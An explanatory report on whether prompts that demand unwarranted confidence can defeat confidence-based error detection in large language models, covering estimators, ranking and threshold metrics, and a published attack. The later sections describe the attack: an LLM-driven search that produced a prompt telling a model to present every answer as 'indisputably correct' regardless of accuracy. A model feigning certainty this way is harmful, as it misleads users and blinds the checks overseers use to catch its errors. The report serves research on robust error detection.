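# Can prompts that demand unwarranted confidence defeat confidence-based error detection in large language models?

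## How a model's own confidence is used to catch its errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent text whether or not it is true. Uncertainty estimation techniques use the model's own confidence to spot untrue answers, so they need no outside source or reference answer. A program measures how much probability the model assigned to its answer, or how often the model gives the same answer when asked again, and flags answers with low confidence. A system can then withhold those answers or pass them to a person.

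Using a model's own confidence to catch its errors has a weakness, because the same model reads the prompt, and a prompt can ask for confidence. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 techniques against this weakness by instructing models to sound certain. How such an instruction can harm a technique depends on what the technique measures, and most of them start from the way a model produces text.

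### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has already written. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. For an answer $s$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

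$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

where $s_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before the $l$-th.

Because tokens are sampled at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used both settings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They generated one answer at temperature 0.1 and graded it as the model's best attempt, then generated ten more at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied.

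Scatter helps detect one kind of error. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because which answer appears depends on an irrelevant detail like the random seed. They state that their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data and repeats it run after run. A wrong answer that has high probability and stays the same on resampling is a confident error, and neither the probabilities nor the scatter give a detector much evidence that it is wrong.

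### What counts as an uncertainty estimator

Researchers have no agreed definition of uncertainty for language models, and many working techniques have no theory behind them. Bakman and colleagues therefore adopt a loose definition. An uncertainty estimator is any function $U(x,\hat y)$ that takes a question $x$ and the model's answer $\hat y$ and returns a number, which should be low when the answer is reliable. Given a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another, a good estimator gives the wrong answer the higher number. The number must also come from the model itself, whether from its text, its probabilities or its internal workings. This excludes checkers that search the web, though they may be very useful.

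*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which belongs to the question and describes how widely the possible answers spread, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. If three of five samples agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the question has a single level of uncertainty, but the three matching answers deserve more trust than the other two. In the paper's experiments, answer-specific scores were better than question-level scores at predicting whether an individual answer was right. Bakman and colleagues' definition uses $U$ for both, treating a question-level score as one that gives every answer to the question the same number.

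### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest estimator uses a single answer. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a study of machine translation and speech recognition, averaged over length, which leads to the length-normalised log-probability:

$$\text{LNS}(x,s)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. This mean is at most zero, and reversing its sign turns it into an uncertainty score. Averaging corrects for length, because each extra token multiplies the answer's total probability by another number below one. An answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.81. Twenty such tokens have a total probability of about 0.12, although the model's confidence at each step is the same. The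 mean log-probability is about −0.105 in both cases.

Length normalisation is more a convention than a principle. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly true. In their tests, it made a large difference on a reading-comprehension set with answers of mixed length, but none on trivia questions with very short answers.

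Several later estimators also use token probabilities. MARS gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, so "Paris" counts for more than "the capital is". LARS trains a small neural network on the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. All of these are log-probability scores for this report's purposes, since they depend on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* that production systems may not expose these probabilities.

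A harder problem is that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. A model may divide its probability between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris", even though both sentences state the same fact.

### Scores from repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced to deal with this, measures the spread over meanings instead of sentences. The procedure samples several answers to the question and then sorts them into groups that mean the same thing. A second and much smaller model does the sorting. It checks whether each of two answers follows from the other, with the question as context, and puts them together only if the inference holds in both directions. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over the sentences that express it,

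$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of those sums:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with three answers to the question about France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when all three are counted separately. It falls to 0.33 when the first two are combined into one meaning with probability 0.9.

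No one can list every possible meaning, so in practice the sum covers only the groups found in the samples. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to one. The 2023 version averaged $-\log P(c\mid x)$ over the groups. Bakman and colleagues give that formula for their experiments, which used five samples per question.

Both forms of semantic entropy sort the sampled answers into groups and use token probabilities to weight each group. The score can therefore change when the probabilities change, even if the sampled texts stay the same.

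A discrete variant drops the probabilities and weighs each group by its share of the samples. Suppose a system asks five times where the first modern Olympic Games took place. Three answers amount to Athens, one is Paris and one is Olympia. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and with natural logarithms the discrete entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.2+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.95$$

Five answers that all mean Athens have a discrete semantic entropy of 0, and five with different meanings have the maximum for five samples, about 1.61. A score of 0 doesn't show that the answer is correct, because five answers of Paris would also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete variant performed about as well as the full one.

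The sorting model must put two answers either in the same group or in different groups, even when they are related but not equivalent, like "Olympia" and "Greece". Two other estimators in the 2025 experiment use degrees of similarity instead.

Eccentricity, which Lin and colleagues proposed, starts with a similarity value between 0 and 1 for every pair of sampled answers. The method treats the answers as a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and uses linear algebra to convert the network into coordinates that place answers with similar meanings close together. The score reflects how far the answers lie from their common centre, so scattered answers score higher than tightly clustered ones. The distance of a single answer from the centre also serves as a measure of confidence in that answer.

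Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (*Kernel Language Entropy*, 2024) start from a similar network. They criticize semantic entropy for treating "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". Their method turns the similarities between answers into a matrix and computes its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics that extends ordinary entropy to mixtures of overlapping states. Answers that overlap in meaning add less to the total than answers with nothing in common, and a single answer gives zero.

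Both methods, like the discrete variant of semantic entropy, are agreement-based estimators because they need only the texts of the answers. They rely on some randomness in sampling. Lin and colleagues note that all such scores degenerate at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token.

The 19 estimators include two further families. Self-checking methods prompt the model to assess its own answer. P(True) measures the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when prompted to judge that answer, while another method has the model state its confidence as a number. Internal-state methods use the model's activations or attention patterns while it answers, for instance with a small classifier trained on the activations at the last token, so they require access to the model's internals.

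### How researchers grade the scores

To grade an estimator, researchers first have to decide which of the model's answers were right, so they use questions with known answers. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word sequence overlapped enough with the reference answer, a rule that works for one-word answers but is less reliable for full sentences. Later work mostly uses a language model to compare the two. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5, checked its judgments by hand, and found that about 95% were right. Bakman and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the model's answer and the reference, and left out questions that the model had refused to answer. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the two models they tested, so in half of the experiment it graded its own answers, though with the reference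 to compare them against.

Once answers have been labelled right or wrong, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect estimator scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues averaged AUROC over 30 pairings of models and question sets and got 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning, and 0.698 for P(True). Because the models were of the Llama 2 generation, these figures indicate how the methods compared in 2024 but not how well they perform on current systems.

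PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, is closer to how a system would use the scores. Sort the answers by uncertainty, throw out the most uncertain one, note the accuracy of the rest, throw out the next, and so on. The accuracies trace a curve. PRR compares the area $A$ under that curve with the areas for a random order and for an oracle that throws out every wrong answer first:

$$PRR=\frac{A_{\text{estimator}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

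Suppose the estimator orders two right and two wrong answers, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. Accuracy is 0.5 with all four kept, then 0.67, 0.5 and 1 as the most uncertain remaining answer is removed each time, for a total of 2.67. The oracle's total is 3.17, and a random order averages 2. PRR is the estimator's gain over random order divided by the oracle's, which is 0.67 / 1.17, or about 0.57. The AUROC is 0.75, because three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order.

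A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. PRR can also be negative, although Bakman and colleagues give 0 and 1 as the ends of its range. Malinin and Gales call a negative value a sign of "perverse" uncertainty estimates, which are higher for good answers than for bad ones. One way of combining estimators in the 2025 paper scored −0.02. If the four answers above were in exactly the wrong order, PRR would be −1. The measure is still in regular use. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes it the main metric for comparing estimators on language models, and *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies it to programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning.

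AUROC and PRR measure ranking quality using only the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes neither metric. But the same shift could greatly change which answers a system flags if it uses a fixed threshold.

Calibration is a separate property and concerns the numbers themselves. Biéchy and colleagues take as a model's confidence the share of samples that give its most common answer, which for the Olympic example is 0.6. Confidence $c$ is perfectly calibrated if answers at that level are right a fraction $c$ of the time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap:

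$$ECE=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(\text{correct}\mid c)-c\rvert\,\big]$$

Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 60 right, the gap in that bin is 0.3. If it gives another 100 at 0.6 and again gets 60 right, that bin has no gap, and the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 answers is 0.15. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* that only scores between 0 and 1 can be tested this way. Eccentricity and raw entropies must therefore be converted into probabilities first.

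A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for detecting errors. If a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.6, the ECE is zero even though right and wrong answers have the same score. Müller and colleagues warn against judging estimators on ECE alone for a related reason. Their benchmark covers 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models, and it gives some indication of how well the basic signals work before anyone tampers with them. The share of agreeing samples was the best calibrated of the sequence-level scores. Stated confidence was biased and only weakly related to correctness, and training models to follow instructions had pushed their token probabilities towards the extremes.

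### The attack

In this attack, someone places an instruction $p$ to sound certain, whether or not the model is right, before the question $x$. The model then receives $p+x$ instead of $x$. The model's weights and the estimator's code don't change. The correct answer doesn't change either, so the comparison is fair, and a robust estimator should separate right answers from wrong ones about as well with the instruction as without it. Bakman and colleagues describe this as a prompt injection attack, which means slipping instructions into a model's input, with the uncertainty estimator as the target.

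Every probability in the formulas above depends on the model's input. Replacing $x$ with $p+x$ can change the token probabilities, the samples drawn from them, and the activations inside the network. Answers may also change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so researchers have to label the answers produced under the instruction before they compute AUROC or PRR.

At least three parties could insert a prompt that demands unwarranted confidence. The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, writes instructions that the model reads before every question, and may ask for a confident tone without considering the error detector. A user can type the instruction along with the question, perhaps to get an answer past a filter. Someone else can plant it in a document, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads during its task. Bakman and colleagues tested only the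 simplest arrangement, with the instruction directly before the question, which is close to what an operator or a user could do. An instruction inside a document must also get the model to treat text it was given to read as an order to follow.

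## What would count as defeating error detection

A prompt can make a model sound surer without making its errors harder to find. If confidence rises in the same way on every question, the least confident answers remain the least confident, and a detector that looks for them will still find them. Whether the attack has worked depends on how a system uses the confidence scores, and three things can fail separately.

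Ranking fails when uncertainty scores place wrong answers above right ones less often than before. This hurts a company whose staff check, say, the most doubtful 5% of each day's answers, and it appears as a fall in AUROC or PRR. Calibration fails when confidence no longer matches accuracy, which misleads anyone who reads the number as a probability. A threshold fails when it misses errors it used to catch. Many systems withhold every answer whose score passes a value chosen in advance, and a prompt may shift the scores of wrong answers so that they no longer pass it.

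### When every confidence rises by the same rule

Suppose the prompt leaves the model's answers alone and turns each confidence $c$ into $f(c)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing (a higher input always gives a higher output). For a right answer with confidence $c_r$ and a wrong one with confidence $c_w$,

$$c_r>c_w \iff f(c_r)>f(c_w)$$

The rise keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC can't change. PRR can't change either, because answers drop out in the same order as before, and the areas for a random and a perfect order depend only on how many answers are right. *Why Don't You Know?* stops discarding answers at 75%, because the accuracies become unstable when few remain, but its version of PRR also uses only the order of the confidence scores.

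Take five answers. Three are right, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two are wrong, with 0.70 and 0.40. Of the six right-wrong pairs, only one is in the wrong order (the right answer at 0.60 sits below the wrong one at 0.70), so AUROC is 5/6. Now let the prompt close four fifths of the distance between each confidence and certainty:

$$f(c)=1-\frac{1-c}{5}$$

Confidence in the right answers moves to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, and in the wrong ones to 0.94 and 0.88. AUROC stays at 5/6 and PRR at about 0.75. But mean confidence rises from 0.68 to 0.936 while accuracy stays at 0.6, so average overconfidence grows from 0.08 to 0.336. A rule that flags answers below 0.75 used to catch both errors, with one false alarm, but now catches neither.

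All the information is still there. An operator who knew about the prompt could move the cut-off to 0.95 and flag the same three answers as before, but one who didn't know would keep the old cut-off and flag nothing.

A rise in confidence can also improve calibration. If the model had answered 94% of such questions correctly, the same prompt would have brought its mean confidence almost level with its accuracy.

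Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach the same point from the opposite direction in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Engineers often repair such a classifier's calibration after training by passing its scores through an increasing function. For any given share of inputs accepted, the repaired scores select the same inputs as the old ones, so the repair improves calibration without improving the selection. When Rabanser and Papernot tried a common repair on image classifiers, calibration error dropped but the distance from a perfect ranking hardly changed.

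Bakman and colleagues used PRR to evaluate their experiment on confidence-demanding prompts. A drop in PRR means the ranking got worse. A steady PRR shows only that the ranking was preserved, and a confidence threshold could still have stopped catching errors altogether.

### What does damage the ranking

A prompt need not apply the same increasing function to every answer. Even a uniform change inside the model can affect the scores unevenly. A model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option and converts these logits into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a smaller temperature makes the model more decisive on every input. Rabanser and Papernot give two inputs with three options each. In the first, the leading option's logit is 1 above those of two equal rivals. In the second, one rival is 0.1 behind the leader and the other is 3 behind. At temperature 3, the confidences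 are 0.411 for the first input and 0.428 for the second. At temperature 1, their order reverses, with confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. Such swaps require closely matched inputs, and Rabanser and Papernot expect few of them. However, their analysis covers a single choice among fixed options, whereas a written answer involves a sequence of choices.

Tied scores do more harm. In the five-answer example, the prompt might make the model report 1.0 for every answer it used to score at 0.60 or above and leave the 0.40 unchanged. Four answers then share a score, and AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.75 if a tie counts as half a correct ordering, which is the usual convention. If the last answer also goes to 1.0, AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones.

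Some scores are prone to ties even without an attack. Discrete semantic entropy computed from five samples has only seven possible values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that stated confidence tends to bunch near the top of the scale across 30 open models. Their small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano suggests how much this bunching reduces accuracy. The model answered each question 16 times, and its answers were put to a vote weighted by stated confidence. The vote was right 75.3% of the time with three verbal levels of confidence and 78.3% with scores from 0 to 10. An unweighted vote was right 73.1% of the time.

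Noise is a subtler problem, because it undermines the reassuring result about uniform rises. An estimator that draws a handful of samples would give a slightly different score with another handful. Say each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two answers whose true scores differ by $d$ then end up in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

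where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, the right answer at 0.80 and the wrong one at 0.70 are 0.10 apart. With $\sigma=0.03$ they swap just under 1% of the time. After the rise they are at 0.96 and 0.94, only 0.02 apart, and the same noise swaps them about 32% of the time. The prompt has preserved the order in principle but squeezed the scores so close together that ordinary noise can undo it. If the noise shrinks along with the gaps, the order is safe again, so the outcome depends on the estimator.

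The most direct way to ruin a ranking is to raise confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. The table compares such an uneven rise with the even one. In both cases, confidence rises on all five answers, by the same average amount.

| | Before | Even rise | Uneven rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Right answer | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Right answer | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
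| Wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mean confidence | 0.68 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| PRR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Errors below 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

So the average rise in confidence, which is the easiest thing to measure, gives no clue to whether the ranking survived. (PRR stays above zero in the last column because the single most confident answer is still right, and PRR gives that answer a lot of weight.)

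Zhang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that real prompts don't affect stated confidence evenly. They put criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," in front of classification tasks for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mean stated confidence rose from 8.43 out of 10 to between 8.61 and 8.81, depending on the kind of remark. The correlation between stated confidence and the probability the model gave its answer fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. If every stated score had risen along the same straight line and the probabilities had not changed, the correlation would have stayed the same. The drop doesn't prove that stated confidence ranked the answers less well, because a curved but still increasing rule can also lower this type of correlation, and agreement with the model's own probabilities is not the same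 as agreement with the truth.

A prompt that raises confidence evenly can still spoil the ranking if only some users attach it. This may happen on a live service, whereas Bakman and colleagues put the same instruction before every question in a test. Suppose the service produces the five answers twice, once without the prompt and once with the even rise in confidence. AUROC is 5/6 within each group but drops to 17/24, about 0.71, when the ten answers are pooled, because wrong answers at 0.94 and 0.88 from the prompted group outrank correct answers at 0.80 and 0.60 from the unprompted group. A team that reviews each day's least confident answers would spend its time on users who hadn't used the prompt.

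A fall in AUROC can also overstate the harm, because the prompt may change the answers themselves. Suppose confidence rises evenly again, but the model now gets the fifth question right, still with a confidence of 0.88. Accuracy improves from 0.6 to 0.8. The only remaining error has a confidence of 0.94, higher than two of the four right answers, so AUROC is 0.5. The detector appears to fail because the model corrected the error that was easiest to detect. Studies therefore need to report accuracy alongside AUROC.

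### When a fixed threshold stops catching errors

An operator chooses a threshold by running the model on questions with known answers, called a calibration set, and finding the score that gives the desired result, such as catching 80% of the errors. Despite the set's name, this procedure doesn't require the scores to be calibrated in the sense of matching accuracy. The operator then applies the threshold to unlabelled questions.

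Bakman and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over, using a measure they call average recall error. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. For a target recall $r^*$, they found a threshold that reached it on the calibration set, applied the threshold to the test set and noted the recall $r$ it achieved there. They repeated this for every target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and averaged the misses:

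$$ARE=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^*\in\mathcal{R}}|r^*-r|$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of targets. A score of 0 means that every threshold met its target. If the thresholds catch no errors at any target, the average is 0.5. The even rise has this effect on the five answers above when each threshold is only just high enough for its target.

The experiment used 500 calibration questions and 1,000 test questions, with results averaged over five runs. The test questions came from TriviaQA. The calibration questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (a similar set of factual questions), or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average recall error for eight of the 19 estimators, by the source of the calibration questions.

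| Estimator | TriviaQA: Llama | TriviaQA: GPT | Natural Questions: Llama | Natural Questions: GPT | GSM8K: Llama | GSM8K: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.289 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
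| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.280 | 0.142 |

On Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy and P(True) appear equally reliable when the calibration questions are also trivia, with an error of 0.035 each. When the thresholds are set on mathematics problems instead, the error rises to 0.073 for semantic entropy and to 0.255 for P(True), about half the error of a threshold that catches nothing.

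Every figure partly reflects chance, because two random samples differ even when the calibration and test questions come from the same source. If $n$ of the calibration answers and $m$ of the test answers are wrong, chance alone produces an average recall error of roughly $0.31\sqrt{1/n+1/m}$. With 150 wrong answers out of 500 in the calibration set and 300 out of 1,000 in the test set, that is about 0.03, close to most of the figures in the first column. A threshold set on matching data was therefore about as good as samples of that size allow. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are also too small to mean much. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, several estimators did slightly better with thresholds from mathematics than with thresholds from trivia, which is hard to explain except as noise.

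Stated confidence was the exception on matching data, at 0.172 for Llama-3-8B, probably because many answers were tied. When stated confidence takes only a few round values, the operator has few places to set a threshold, and raising it from one value to the next flags a whole block of answers at once.

The reverse test, which used mathematics problems as the test set, gave similar results. When the thresholds came from trivia instead of mathematics, the error on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.020 to 0.068 for semantic entropy and from 0.022 to 0.260 for P(True). LARS on GPT-4o-mini had the largest error in either test, 0.395, even though its training data had included both kinds of question. Only MARS, semantic entropy and the two versions of eccentricity stayed below 0.10 throughout. These four methods come from more than one family, since MARS is a log-probability score and eccentricity is agreement-based.

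Bakman and colleagues varied the questions in this experiment, not the instruction, so applying the result to confidence-demanding prompts requires an inference. The inference has a sound basis, since recall depends on where the scores of wrong answers fall, and a new instruction can move those scores just as a new subject can. Going from trivia to mathematics is a drastic change, though, and adding one sentence before the same question may have a much smaller effect. On the other hand, average recall error rises equally whether a detector catches too many errors or too few, whereas a demand for confidence should mostly lead to missed errors, which are more harmful.

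Thresholds don't always fail when conditions change. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes applying thresholds chosen on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, to another benchmark, FactScore. The error rates were worse than on LongFact but stayed broadly in line with the targets. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of questions about images, makes the same distinction between ranking and thresholds and tests the two separately. A threshold chosen on one model's answers often remained useful when applied unchanged to another model's answers on five datasets, but the results were not good enough to guarantee a limit on errors.

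Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They kept the threshold fixed and changed the wording around the question. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice science questions, and the system withheld any answer to which the model gave too little probability. The threshold was meant to keep errors below 10% of the questions answered. The error rate was 7.3% with the standard wording and 7.8% with a formal, academic wording. It rose to 20.3% with a wording that asked for step-by-step reasoning, even though the system withheld more answers than before.

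Neither wording demanded confidence, so this result shows what changing the instructions can do, not what demanding confidence does. A misplaced threshold doesn't fully explain the result, because the reasoning prompt also seems to have made the answers themselves worse. With that prompt, the wrong answers that got through made up about 13.7% of all questions, and some of the withheld answers were surely wrong too. With the standard wording, the model's errors came to 12.6% of all questions even when it answered every one. A new threshold brought errors back down to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 87% originally. If the prompt had only changed the scores without changing their order, a new threshold would have restored the full 87%.

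## How a confidence-demanding prompt is searched for

Salem and colleagues compared ordinary wordings not chosen to do harm, while Bakman and colleagues looked for a harmful one. For Llama-3-8B, they used three short hand-written sentences that tell the model to "be confident" and to "avoid hesitation or uncertainty". For GPT-4o-mini, they started with the same sentences, had a language model rewrite them over 15 rounds, and kept the version that did the most damage.

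### Where the first wording came from

Bakman and colleagues call the hand-written instruction a "confidence booster" and credit it to Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025), in *Battling Misinformation*. Sakib and colleagues, however, varied how confident the user sounded. They put a false statement before a related question and opened with "As we know", "I think" or "I guess". One of their 209 prompts asserts that the sun rises in the west, then asks how long it takes to go from sunrise to sunset. The attack succeeded if the model answered without correcting the mistake. None of the prompts tells the model to be confident, and the experiment didn't measure the model's own confidence.

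The two papers share only the idea that a confident tone in the prompt can change a model's behaviour. Replacing "As we know" with "I think" made the attack less successful on six of the eight open models (on Falcon, the success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1%), but more successful on Phi 3 (from 52.6% to 91.9%) and Llama 3.1 (from 4.8% to 7.7%). These results gave little reason to expect that a demand for confidence would disrupt an uncertainty estimator, and Bakman and colleagues proposed the idea as a hypothesis.

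### The search, round by round

The search used 150 questions from the training portion of TriviaQA. Each round had four steps:

1. A language model reads a brief and writes a new version of the instruction.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the 150 questions with that version in front of each.
3. The researchers measure how well three estimators pick out the wrong answers, and what share of the answers is right. The estimators are the length-normalised log-probability, eccentricity and kernel language entropy.
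4. They add the new version and its four results to the record that the language model reads in the next round.

The brief gives the language model the role of "Prompt Tuner". It describes the three estimators only in general terms, as one that uses log-probabilities and two that sample several answers and check their agreement. The task is to write prompts that make all three less effective without changing the model's accuracy. The brief then lists all earlier attempts and their results.

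The search takes little computing. If it drew five samples per question in addition to the graded answer, 15 rounds required about 13,500 short answers. The search also requires questions with known answers and, for one of the three scores, access to token probabilities.

Write $Q_k(p)$ for the ranking quality of estimator $k$ on the 150 questions when instruction $p$ precedes each of them, and $A(p)$ for the model's accuracy. The search then looks for

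$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}Q_k(p)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A(p)\approx A_0$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy without the instruction. The simple average is an assumption, because Bakman and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three scores. They don't specify how much change in accuracy they would have tolerated either, or which model wrote the prompts. With equal weights, agreement-based estimators make up two thirds of the objective. Those estimators later proved more resistant than the log-probability scores, and neglect during the search can't be the reason.

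The condition on accuracy is needed because a prompt can also lower ranking quality by changing the answers. But the condition only applies to overall accuracy. If a prompt makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though the errors to be detected are different.

The winning prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to present every answer as "indisputably correct" and to use "emphatic language". Unlike the hand-written version, which did not mention wrong answers, it tells the model to do this "regardless of whether the information is actually accurate".

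### A method for better prompts, turned around

The search follows a method designed to improve prompts. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wanted to replace the trial and error by which people find instructions that work. They looked for the instruction $\rho$ with the highest average score over questions $Q$ and desired answers $A$:

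$$\rho^{*}=\arg\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\big[f(\rho,Q,A)\big]$$

A language model is given a few examples of a task and generates possible instructions for it, 50 by default. A program tests each instruction on training questions, drops those that score low and returns the best. On 24 language tasks, the instructions found this way for InstructGPT matched or beat those written by people.

This method does not require $f$ to measure something desirable, and the search can raise $f$ in unintended ways. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that make a model more truthful, some of the selected instructions scored very highly because the model replied "No comment", which is never false but tells the user very little. The accuracy condition in the attack guards against a similar shortcut.

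Using the method against an estimator requires one change. Zhou and colleagues can score each question separately and average the results, but ranking quality compares right answers with wrong ones, so it can't be measured on a single question. Each version of the attack prompt therefore needs a batch of answers before it can be scored.

The feedback also differs, because Zhou and colleagues generate all their candidates at once by default. They tried asking for variations on the best ones, but this added little, and the top instruction tended to stay the same. The attack's record of past attempts is closer to the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which shows the language model the 20 best earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. The paper compared this with writing 50 prompts at once on GSM8K, the school mathematics set.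 None of the 50 beat the starting sentence, which had a test accuracy of 60.8%. The search with feedback reached 76.3% after about 40 prompts.

### The stated goal and the suggested tactic

The brief's stated goal is to reverse the model's confidence, so that confidence is low on correct answers and high on wrong ones. But it recommends making the model assert high confidence in every answer, which would have a very different effect on the ranking.

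The table shows what happens to the ranking of the five answers from the earlier example in each case.

| Effect of the prompt | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Confidence rises on every answer and the order stays the same | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Every answer reaches the same top confidence | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every wrong answer gets more confidence than every right one | 0 | −1.16 |

Followed literally, an instruction to "always be confident" might therefore leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. At its most extreme, it reduces the estimator to guessing. The estimator can do worse than guessing only if confidence rises more on wrong answers than on right ones. The instruction doesn't specify this, but it may happen anyway because confidence in wrong answers often starts lower and has more room to rise.

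Reaching the stated goal of a complete reversal would be much harder. The same instruction precedes every question, so it carries no information about which answers are right. The model would have to identify its own errors and raise its confidence in only those. A complete reversal would also be easier to undo. An operator who noticed it could invert the scores and have a perfect detector, but could not recover any order from scores that are all equal.

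In practice the search selected prompts by score, and any drop in ranking quality counted, whatever its cause. The brief also invites "creative or straightforward" designs. The winning prompt still follows the tactic, because it demands certainty about every answer and contains nothing that would make the model less sure when it is right.

### What fifteen rounds can and can't establish

Choosing the most damaging of 15 prompts tends to exaggerate the damage. Even if all 15 were equally harmful, their measured scores would differ by chance, and the search would pick the prompt with the lowest score. If the chance errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, that score falls on average $1.74\sigma$ below the true value.

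With 45 wrong answers among 150 and a true AUROC of 0.80, $\sigma$ is about 0.04, so the selected prompt would look about 0.07 more harmful than it is. The overestimate is probably smaller in practice, because the prompts are all tested on the same questions and so share some of their sampling error. PRR has its own sampling error, but selection biases it in the same direction.

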